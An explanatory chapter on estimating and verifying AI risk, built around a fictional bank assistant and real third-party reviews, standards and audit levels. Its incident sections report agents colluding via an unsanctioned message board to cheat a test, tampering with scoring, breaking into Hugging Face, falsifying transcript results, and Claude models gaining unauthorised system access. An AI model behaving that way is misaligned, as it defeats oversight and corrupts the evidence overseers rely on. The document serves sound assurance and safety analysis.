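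An argument that safeguards keep risk low needs evidence that they are working now. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary from a security perspective, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that sorts content, in this case to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Any risk estimate made during those months that assumed the classifier had no gap would have been too low.

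Past behaviour is the hardest of these to rely on, because a model may recognise a test and behave better in it. Combining several lines of behavioural evidence helps only if they don't share this weakness. Suppose four methods each have a 50% chance of exposing a misaligned model. All four would miss it about 6% of the time if they fail independently, but could miss it 50% of the time if they all fail whenever the model recognises a test.

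The arguments fit together in the same way as the bank's error rate and miss rate:

P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(tries, if capable) × P(safeguards fail, if a capable model tries).

Multiplying invented values of 10%, 5% and 20% gives 0.1%, where the 20% is the chance that a model gets past the safeguards. But assessors often measure safeguards against weaker models. If a model capable of the harm would get past them 80% of the time, the result rises to 0.4%. Nobody can measure these inputs well, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing which assumption matters most. An honest estimate includes a range or a defined term such as "low", the models and dates it covers, the argument it depends on most, and what finding would overturn it.

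### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a prominent attempt to estimate the remaining risk. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in its previous report to "low". It supports the new rating with eight claims, in much the same form as the bank's assurance case.

The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them cause harm unnoticed. The next three concern behaviour. Anthropic considers the expected harm from misalignment it knows about to be low. It thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects the model's behaviour generally, and that the expected harm from severe misalignment it has missed in certain contexts only is low. Two more claims are about safeguards. The seventh is that Anthropic has considered enough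 ways for things to go wrong, which corresponds to the bank's claim that its list of harms is complete. The eighth covers misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately.

The argument is weakest on safeguards. If a model were severely misaligned in general and Anthropic did not know it, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low risk rating therefore depends heavily on the models being unable to do the harm or not being misaligned. Anthropic gives reasons to doubt both, since the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often.

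Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

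Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

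The reason for the low rating matters because next year's model may be able to do what this year's cannot, while a good monitoring system might work on both. If the rating rests on limited capability, Anthropic has to establish it again with each stronger model, and METR's June evaluation shows that suitable tests are already hard to find.

METR had reached similar conclusions before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of their limited capabilities. In May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic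 had counted a missing response as a negative one. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the claim, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research, with much greater access. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). All four reviews come from one reviewer and cover different risks and models, so they are not four independent confirmations that Anthropic's models are safe. The margin also appears to be shrinking.

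Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the October review. On 4 December its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote to a committee of the British Parliament about a separate METR report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. White broadly accepted the report's conclusions but refused to supply the redacted material, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive. White conceded that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

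In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR but was expressing personal views, thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify or disprove. A rating of "low", for example, needs a definition as exact as the bank's 1% limit before an outsider can test it. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence instead of just checking what companies assert.

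### Sampling live answers

Once the assistant is in use, the bank can compare its estimated error rate with the rate in the answers customers receive. Suppose staff check a random sample of 1,000 live answers each month. At the estimated rate of 0.4%, they should find about four errors, but one month they find 11.

If the old estimate were still correct, the chance of finding 11 or more would be about 0.3%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The best estimate of the new rate is 1.1%, which is already above the bank's limit. The interval is about 0.6% to 2.0%, so roughly 600 to 2,000 wrong answers a month may now be reaching customers.

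The bank first has a second person mark the 11 answers again, in case a new member of staff has been stricter. It then looks for a common cause. If seven of the 11 concern a travel card the bank launched that month, the questions have changed. If the errors are spread over familiar subjects, the system may have changed. To help distinguish the two, the bank gives the assistant a reserved set of old questions, because a higher error rate on unchanged questions points to the system. Testers call both kinds of change drift.

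Before it looks at the results, the bank needs to decide how many errors in a monthly sample will trigger an investigation. If the threshold were eight and the true error rate stayed at 0.4%, the bank would have a 47% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the threshold to 11 would reduce that chance to about 3%, but the bank would often miss a real problem. If the true error rate doubled to 0.8%, a single monthly sample would have only an 18% chance of reaching 11 errors.

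Adding up the results over three months makes slow changes easier to detect. The bank would then expect 12 errors in 3,000 answers. The chance of 21 or more errors is about 1% if nothing has changed and 76% if the error rate has doubled. Three separate monthly samples, with an alarm at 11 errors, would catch the doubling only 46% of the time. The bank can use the monthly alarm for sudden faults and the three-month total for gradual ones.

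Complaints help find particular faults but give a poor estimate of how common those faults are. If 5% of customers who receive a wrong answer complain, 400 errors produce 20 complaints. A rise to 30 could mean errors have increased by half, or that the bank has made the complaint button more visible. Complaints also come mainly from people who noticed the error. The random sample includes conversations where the customer didn't notice, though it will usually miss a fault that affects only one conversation in 50,000.

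### When evidence expires

The bank should test again before the next monthly sample if a change removes a reason to believe the old results.

| What happens | What it puts in doubt | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| The technology company updates the model | The 2% error rate and the security tests | Repeats both before customers use the new version |
| The bank launches a new card | Whether the test questions resemble live ones | Adds questions about the card |
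| The bank lets the assistant make payments | The argument that it cannot move money | Revises the list of harms and tests for theft |
| Staff find 11 errors in a monthly sample | The estimate of 400 wrong answers a month | Looks for the cause and tests the complete system again |
| Another firm reports a successful attack on the same model | Security tests that did not include the attack | Tries the attack on its own assistant |

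Evidence should also have an expiry date, because some changes go unnoticed. Anthropic's classifier gap lasted eleven months. If the bank plants a few errors every week, it will soon notice if the second check stops running, but it will take longer to notice a smaller decline. Ten planted errors a month are too few to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 70%.

Evidence about the most advanced models goes out of date especially quickly. Anthropic's August report covers the period up to 15 July, and METR's review of its misalignment section appeared on 20 October. By late November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, so a buyer who then read METR's agreement that the risk was low would have been reading about earlier models.

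### How an incident corrects earlier evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

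In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat in the test between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

The agents were supposed to work separately during the test, but within hours they shared a general way of cheating. Any scores from those runs would be poor evidence of how well the model can do the intended tasks. They would also be much less certain than the number of runs suggests, because the attempts were not independent. Because the agents influenced one another, the break-in is closer to one observation than to 700, so the figure of 700 out of 1,200 doesn't show that a single agent has a 58% chance of joining an attack.

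The incident also weakened the case for separate environments as a safeguard against agents cooperating. An estimate that relied on this safeguard would have been wrong, however well each agent behaved when evaluators tested it alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had assessed the risk from agents working inside four companies, including OpenAI, a few months earlier. Its evidence remains useful as history, but a current estimate must also account for what happened in July.

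Records of an agent's actions need checking too. In more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI provided, agents had deliberately falsified some of the recorded results. The falsifications that the investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice, and they saw no case where an agent had succeeded in changing the original source of the transcripts. Agents also rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Still, designers of monitors that rely on such transcripts can no longer assume the transcripts are accurate, and should compare them with logs that the agents cannot alter.

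The investigation did not measure important parts of the residual risk. Under the agreement with OpenAI, it did not cover how well the safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI has also disclosed that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that they continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July. The findings are therefore good evidence of what agents did in one week and what they can do, but they do not measure how often such incidents happen.

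To estimate how often incidents occur, companies would have to look for them systematically. The Decoder reports that METR has asked them to log cases of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Even a large search can miss incidents. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

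Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the first scan because it covers far more of the record. But finding all four does not rule out, at 95% confidence, that the method catches only about half of such incidents. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models, and may have found their actions acceptable for the same reasons they did. Planting realistic incidents among the transcripts would better measure how many the search misses, as the bank's 50 planted errors did for its second check.

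## Reporting the evidence in a standard form

The bank estimates that 400 wrong answers a month reach its customers. A customer, a regulator or a buyer at another bank can judge that figure only if they know which version of the assistant the bank tested, what questions it used, and how it calculated the figure from the test results. If every company reports these details in its own way, readers have to work out how each report is organized and may not notice what is missing.

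Standards can apply to three things. Test standards govern how people run a test, including how they choose the questions and mark the answers. Reporting standards govern what they publish about it. Management standards govern how an organisation runs its AI work, including who approves a release and who follows up complaints. A company can do well on one and badly on the others. The bank could have excellent management and still test its assistant on the wrong questions, or run a good test and publish only the most flattering number.

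### Five kinds of technical standard

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, drafted by a committee of experts and published by a standards body. The UK government distinguishes five kinds of standard in its 2024 guidance and explains their uses with the example of a bias audit.

| Kind of standard | What it provides | Question in the bias audit | Standards named |
|---|---|---|---|
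| Foundational and terminological | Shared definitions | What do "bias" and "fairness" mean here? | IEEE P7003, ISO/IEC TR 24027 |
| Interface and architecture | Common formats and protocols | None given | None |
| Measurement and test methods | Methods and metrics | How do we measure bias? | ISO/IEC TR 24027, ISO/IEC TS 12791 |
| Process, management and governance | Good practice for organisations | Which procedures support fair results? | ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 |
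| Product and performance requirements | Criteria and thresholds | How much bias is acceptable? | ISO/IEC TR 24027, ISO/IEC TS 12791 |

Suppose the bank audits whether its assistant passes customers to staff fairly. Of every 100 fluent English speakers, 10 need staff, compared with 20 of every 100 customers with poor English. The assistant passes on 10 in every 100 from each group, all of whom need it. This is fair if both groups should reach staff at the same rate, but unfair if customers who need staff should have the same chance of reaching them, because all the fluent speakers who need staff do and only half of those with poor English do. Two auditors could measure the same conversations perfectly and still disagree about whether the assistant is fair, so they have to agree on a definition first.

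The last row of the table is the weakest. ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes kinds of bias and ways to measure them, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers ways to reduce them. Neither sets an acceptable level of bias, so the auditor or the bank has to choose one. A careful test can be good evidence even if no standard covers it, so the guidance goes too far when it says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Without a standard, though, readers will find the results harder to compare with those of other tests.

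*AI Act and Standardization*, a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité (2026), counted 44 published AI standards from the main international committee in July 2026 and 48 more in development. Several that would help the bank test its assistant were still in development, including ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating systems that process language, and a series on testing AI. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) also describes a proposed standard on assessing whether an AI system's outputs are correct. In February, committee members were still voting on whether to start work on it.

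### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known AI standard that an organisation can be certified against. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, the requirements cover leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement.

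To certify the bank, an auditor would interview staff and read records. The auditor might ask how the bank decides that a new version is ready, then look for the report on the 600 test questions and for evidence that somebody acted on it. The auditor would not normally mark the 600 answers again, so the bank could still get its certificate even if the staff who marked them had missed half the errors.

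The certificate therefore covers the bank's system for managing AI, not the assistant's answers. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, requires them to stop clients from using the certification mark in a way that suggests a product is certified. A buyer should also read the scope on the certificate, because it may cover only one department or activity.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for organisations that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. The main requirement is that certifiers show their audit teams understand AI as well as management, because an auditor who has spent years on factory quality systems may not know what a planted error is or why a model update makes an old test doubtful. Certifiers must also allow enough time for the audit. These rules make it less likely that a lax certifier will undercut a careful one, which was the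 danger in the invented market for assistants.

Accreditation adds another layer of checking. UKAS checks the certifier, the certifier checks the bank's management, and the bank checks the assistant. In September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and 12 more in progress, and was observing audits in the UK, the US, China and India. In November, it accredited its first, the British standards and certification body BSI (2025), which also holds accreditation from the Dutch national body. LRQA has since obtained UKAS accreditation, as has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). UKAS has ended its pilot and now handles applications routinely.

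UKAS has also begun to accredit bodies that certify people, and in August 2026 it accredited PECB (2026) to certify individuals who set up or audit AI management systems. These steps make a certificate easier to rely on for what it covers, but they are not evidence that certified companies' products fail less often.

### The European standards

The European Union plans to use standards to turn the general requirements of its AI Act into detailed ones. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

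One such standard, EN 18286, had completed this process by late 2026. It covers the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. Public comment on the draft closed in January with 1,288 comments, and the draft failed its vote on both the number of countries in favour and the share of population they represent. CEN and CENELEC nevertheless approved a version in June and published it in July. The Commission's listing took effect on 14 October, according to *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, a record by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

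EN 18286 gives companies a recognised way to meet one important set of duties, but like ISO/IEC 42001 it is about how an organisation works. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says that "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are also not interchangeable. ETUC notes that ISO/IEC 42001 is not intended to become a harmonised standard under the Act, so certification to it gives a company no presumption of conformity.

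Most of the others are still drafts. In 2026, CEN and CENELEC sent several to their national members for comment, including *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. The cybersecurity standard is planned for publication in January 2027. Drafts on bias, dataset quality and conformity assessment were also in development in July. The delay has had legal consequences, since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, refers to the late preparation of standards.

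### From model cards to system cards

While committees worked on management and testing, developers and researchers created their own reporting formats. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a short document to accompany each trained model, with nine headings: model details, intended use, relevant factors such as demographic groups, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. One example card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates by age and gender, showing differences between groups that a single average would have hidden.

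A card of a page or two can describe a smile detector fairly well because it does only one thing, but a general-purpose language model does thousands, and its behaviour also depends on the filters and instructions around it. Developers responded with system cards, which describe the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 in March 2023 was about 60 pages long, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 was about 120. A current card usually reports tests of general ability, attempts to misuse the model, tests for dangerous capabilities, signs of misalignment and the developer's reasons for releasing the model.

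These cards contain far more evidence than the early ones, but each developer decides what to include. Two cards may report the same benchmark run with different instructions, numbers of attempts or safeguards, and a reader can easily mistake the effects for differences between the models. Omissions are also harder to notice in 120 pages of results than on a one-page form, where a missing heading is obvious.

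### Fixed fields for test results

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives developers a list of what to report about each test. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and its fields fall into six groups:

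- **Relevance to the threat:** what ability the test measures, how it could contribute to harm, what result would cause concern, and a sample question.
- **Construction and marking:** how many questions there are, what form they take, who wrote and checked the answers, and how people or software marked the model's responses.
- **Elicitation:** which version the testers used, how it differs from the released one, which safeguards were active, and what instructions, tools and attempts the model had.
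- **Performance:** the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Baseline:** how people with stated expertise did on the same questions, or why there is no such comparison.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concludes about the risk, and how the results led to that conclusion.

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. That score could support very different conclusions, depending on the context. It is worrying if experts average 40%, but less so if they average 90%. If the model had safeguards switched on and refused a quarter of the questions, the score could seriously understate its capability. If the developer had set 50% as its threshold for concern, readers would want to know why it released the model anyway.

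A developer could complete every STREAM field for a poor test, such as a benchmark that has little to do with making weapons. But the completed fields would give a specialist the information needed to identify the problem, which a score alone would not provide.

The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains two more templates. One, the Model Documentation Form, is for general-purpose models such as the one the bank licenses. It has fields for the model's provider, release date, architecture, size, input and output types, distribution, licensing, acceptable and intended uses, training process, training data, computing power and energy use. The form marks which items go to the EU's AI Office, which to national authorities and which to companies that build on the model.

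As a company of that last type, the bank would learn what the model is intended for and how to connect it to other software, but not how often it makes up a refund policy, because the form mainly describes what the model is and how its developer made it.

The code's other template, the Safety and Security Model Report, is closer to an assurance case. Developers submit it to the AI Office for the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. The developer describes the model and its behaviour, then explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The developer also describes how it identified, analysed and reduced the risks, and includes reports from independent evaluators or explains why there are none. For each relevant test, it must supply at least five random examples of inputs and outputs,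 so that an official can check whether the answers fit the summary. Five examples are enough to expose an obviously broken test, but far too few to check an error rate. If 10% of the answers were marked wrongly, a random sample of five would contain none of them 59% of the time.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is meant to measure how much companies publish about their models. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it after release. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

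The drop from 58 to 40 somewhat exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Between editions, the researchers revised the indicators and added companies, including the two that scored 14. Without these two, the 2025 average would be about 45, so they explain less than a third of the fall. Researchers would have to score the same companies on the same indicators in both years to tell how much of the rest comes from less disclosure and how much from the different indicators.

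The details are more useful to readers of system cards. Companies tend to report results for capabilities and risks, but disclose much less about their methods, the involvement of outsiders, and overlap between test questions and training data. Their results are also hard to reproduce. STREAM's fields address roughly these gaps. The index also places five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, in the middle of its ranking. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

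A company can score high on the index and still have a poor product, because the index measures openness. If the bank published all its wrong answers, it would become more transparent without reducing its error rate.

### A one-page summary for the bank's assistant

Most people who need evidence about the bank's assistant will never read its full assurance case. The bank can put the essentials on one page and keep the supporting documents available for anyone who wants to check them. The bank and the page below are fictional, and the page uses the figures the bank has collected so far.

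| Field | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Assistant 4.1, December 2026: licensed model, bank's instructions, current price list, price check and second automated check |
| Use tested | Logged-in customers' questions in English about accounts, cards and fees, at 100,000 conversations a month |
| Claims | Wrong answers reaching customers: at most 1% (supported, if the planted errors were realistic). Misstated fees: at most 0.2% (not yet shown). Disclosure of another customer's data: at most one conversation in a million (argued from the design, not measured) |
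| Method | Staff marked drafts for 600 questions drawn at random from one month's conversations, and planted 50 wrong answers to test the second check |
| Result with uncertainty | 12 of 600 drafts wrong, or 2% (95% interval 1.1% to 3.5%). Second check caught 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80% (67% to 89%) |
| Known limits | Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. The price check fails if the price list is out of date |
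| Residual risk | About 400 wrong answers a month, with a likely range of 180 to 840. No severe errors found, but the test is compatible with up to 500 a month |
| Not tested | The complete system on new questions, the look-up under heavy traffic, and questions in Polish, which go to staff |
| Who checked | Bank staff marked the answers. Paid security testers tried to reach other customers' accounts. No independent assessor has reviewed the work |
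| Expiry date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, either check or the range of cards changes |

Because the page includes the severe errors and the unproven claim about fees, a reader can see that the bank has reasonable evidence on wrong answers in general but needs more evidence on fees. If a monthly sample of live answers later shows that the error rate has risen, the bank has to withdraw the page before its expiry date.

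Readers can also use these fields to check what is missing from somebody else's summary. If a summary gives no version, the results may belong to an older product. If it gives no expiry date, the reader should assume that the evidence lapsed at the next model update. If it doesn't describe the use tested, the reader has no basis for applying the results to their own use. If a claim has no stated limit, the company may have decided what counted as success after it saw the results.

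Readers need to know the method behind a result, because the staff may have chosen easy questions, and its uncertainty, because the test may have been very small. One wrong answer in 250 and eight in 2,000 are both error rates of 0.4%, but the 95% interval reaches 2.2% for the first, more than twice the bank's limit, and only about 0.8% for the second. Readers can work out the interval if the summary gives the raw counts. If it gives only a percentage, they should ask for the counts before relying on it.

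Every system has limits, so an empty field for known limits means that nobody looked for them or somebody chose not to publish them. If the list of what wasn't tested is missing, it is safest to treat anything the summary doesn't mention as untested. If there is no figure for residual risk, the reader has to estimate it from the test results and their own number of users, which may be impossible if the company doesn't say how well its safeguards work. If the summary doesn't name who checked the evidence, the company most likely checked it itself.

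None of these omissions proves that a product is bad. A company may have good reason to withhold the details of a successful attack, for instance, so the form should let it write "withheld for security reasons". A fixed form requires the company to distinguish this from "not tested". Buyers can also treat missing information as bad news much more easily when they know which field should contain it.

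### The case for waiting

Critics of early standards worry that experts will appear to agree before they do, and the European committee's work gives some support to this worry. CEN and CENELEC explained in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) that a delayed draft could skip the final vote if it passed the first. The committee would deal with any comments in the next version, after publication. CEN and CENELEC called this measure exceptional and temporary. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the wider plan to speed up the work could undermine consensus.

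EN 18286 failed its first vote, so it did not qualify for that shortcut, and the committee had to work through the 1,288 comments. It was approved five months later, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee fixed the problems or members gave way because companies urgently needed a standard. According to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission told a complainant that it could not share the committee's minutes widely with the public for reasons of data protection and copyright. The notice *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the Ombudsman was still pressing for more openness on 27 November.

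Standard tests also give companies something to train for, as popular benchmarks already do. Standard forms have a milder version of this problem, because companies can learn how vague an answer can be and still fill a field. For example, a company could write "We conducted extensive testing with internal and external experts" under "method" for almost any product.

The technology also changes faster than committees work. The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, and EN 18286 appeared more than three years later. OpenAI helped launch the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and said 18 months later that it had lost its value. If a committee had chosen that benchmark in 2024 as the required test of coding ability, the standard might have been obsolete when it was published.

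### The case for starting now

Waiting also has drawbacks. Without common definitions and reporting, buyers can't compare the bank's figures with a rival's, and another team can't repeat a test if the report leaves out the instructions, the version or the marking rules. Common forms save work too. If an AI supplier sells to 40 banks and each sends its own questionnaire that takes 30 hours to answer, the supplier spends 1,200 hours on them. A shared form might take 60 hours to complete once, plus five hours for each bank's remaining questions, or 260 hours in total. The saving matters most to small suppliers, which would otherwise spend their limited time on paperwork instead of testing.

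The objections are strongest against fixed test questions, which go out of date quickly, and universal pass marks, because the right pass mark depends on the use. They are much weaker against standard reporting fields. The headings of the 2019 model card still make sense for a 2026 language model, although almost every test that developers used in 2019 is now out of date. Experts who disagree about whether 0.4% is acceptable can still agree that a report should give the number of questions and the uncertainty.

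It would make sense to standardise the reporting fields and their definitions first, and to standardise how test questions are drawn and marked while regularly replacing the questions themselves. Pass marks should come last, and be set separately for each use. European standardisation has so far put management before test methods, which is understandable because companies already know how to run and audit management systems. But for a while, buyers will find it easier to find a supplier with certified management than to compare two suppliers' error rates.

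## Having the evidence checked by outsiders

The bank acknowledges in its one-page summary that no independent assessor has reviewed its work. The bank's own staff chose the questions, marked the answers and planted the errors, so a reader has to take their word for all of it. An outside assessor might find that the staff marked too generously. If the assessor confirmed the figures, a buyer at another bank would have more reason to believe them.

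How much an outside check improves the evidence depends on what the bank and the assessor agree before the work starts. They have to settle what the assessor will examine, what the assessor may see, who chooses and pays the assessor, who may publish the results, and what happens afterwards.

### Agreeing the terms

The bank could ask an assessor only to mark the 600 drafts again. That would test the 2% error rate but not the price check, the look-up or the way staff load new price lists. A narrow scope costs less and makes a favourable report easier to get.

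Scope is harder to set at the companies that build the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an assessor can be right about what they examined but wrong about the company. A company runs many models and versions at once, so an assessor can clear the public product and miss an internal tool with wider permissions. Someone may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. And a company may protect its public product well but store the model where a thief could copy it. The paper therefore proposes auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

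Outside assessors can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers set in training. Grey-box access is between the two. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of advanced models had only an ordinary customer's access at the end of 2025. This would not be enough even for the bank. Its claim about disclosing other customers' data depends on the design of the look-up, so an assessor has to read the code.

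If a client refuses access without a good reason, the assessor should count the refusal against the client, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a client could get a better report by hiding its worst records.

The right to publish matters because readers see only published reports. Suppose ten banks each commission a review and four of the reviews are unfavourable. If the banks can withhold those four, the public sees only the six favourable ones and may conclude that every bank's assistant is sound. The client still needs a chance to correct mistakes and protect secrets. Brundage and colleagues would let it point out factual errors and put its objections to the draft on record, but not decide the conclusions. The board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that it is fair.

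The agreement should also cover what happens after the assessor finds a problem. For example, if the assessor finds that the second check misses errors about joint accounts, someone at the bank has to fix it by a set date, and the assessor has to test the fix on new questions. The assessor's report should expire no later than the bank's own one-page summary.

### Four levels of assurance

An outside assessment can mean three weeks of sending questions to a model or several years of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such assessments apart. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

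| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
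| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; incident records; interviews with staff in several departments | Careless safety work; selective reporting of tests; whether the company followed its own release rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that make earlier findings invalid | Collusion among several parties; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply |
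| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all equipment; several separately chosen teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all advanced general-purpose AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced AI companies. When the paper appeared in January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. AAL-4 draws on methods for verifying arms control treaties, and might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

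METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk is among the first audits classed as AAL-1. At that level, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value, so readers can expect the review to catch weak reasoning and missing tests but not a deliberate attempt to mislead METR.

The table is a considered proposal by experts, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI. Nobody has yet compared audits at different levels to see how many more faults the higher ones find. The descriptions of the levels are still useful because auditors who use them have to state what they could have missed.

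An audit of the technology company at any of these levels would give the bank's customers no information about overdraft fees, so the bank needs its own, much smaller check. The outside tests in Singapore's pilot often took 50 to 100 hours. At an invented rate of £150 an hour, a test of that length would cost the bank between £7,500 and £15,000.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have real reasons to keep outsiders away from their systems. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Training methods are valuable trade secrets, and an assessor who works for several competitors could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Privacy law and export controls also limit who may see some of the data. The UK government found that firms also hesitate because they don't know what an assessor needs and worry about handing over too much.

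Companies in other fields routinely share secrets with outsiders, and Brundage and colleagues recommend copying their methods. Auditors can work at the developer's offices, on computers that the developer monitors. In company takeovers, a "clean team" sees the confidential records and passes on only its conclusions, and its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A lead auditor can also divide the work so that no one person sees everything. The bank could do much of this cheaply by removing names and account numbers from its transcripts and giving the assessor a desk and a locked-down laptop.

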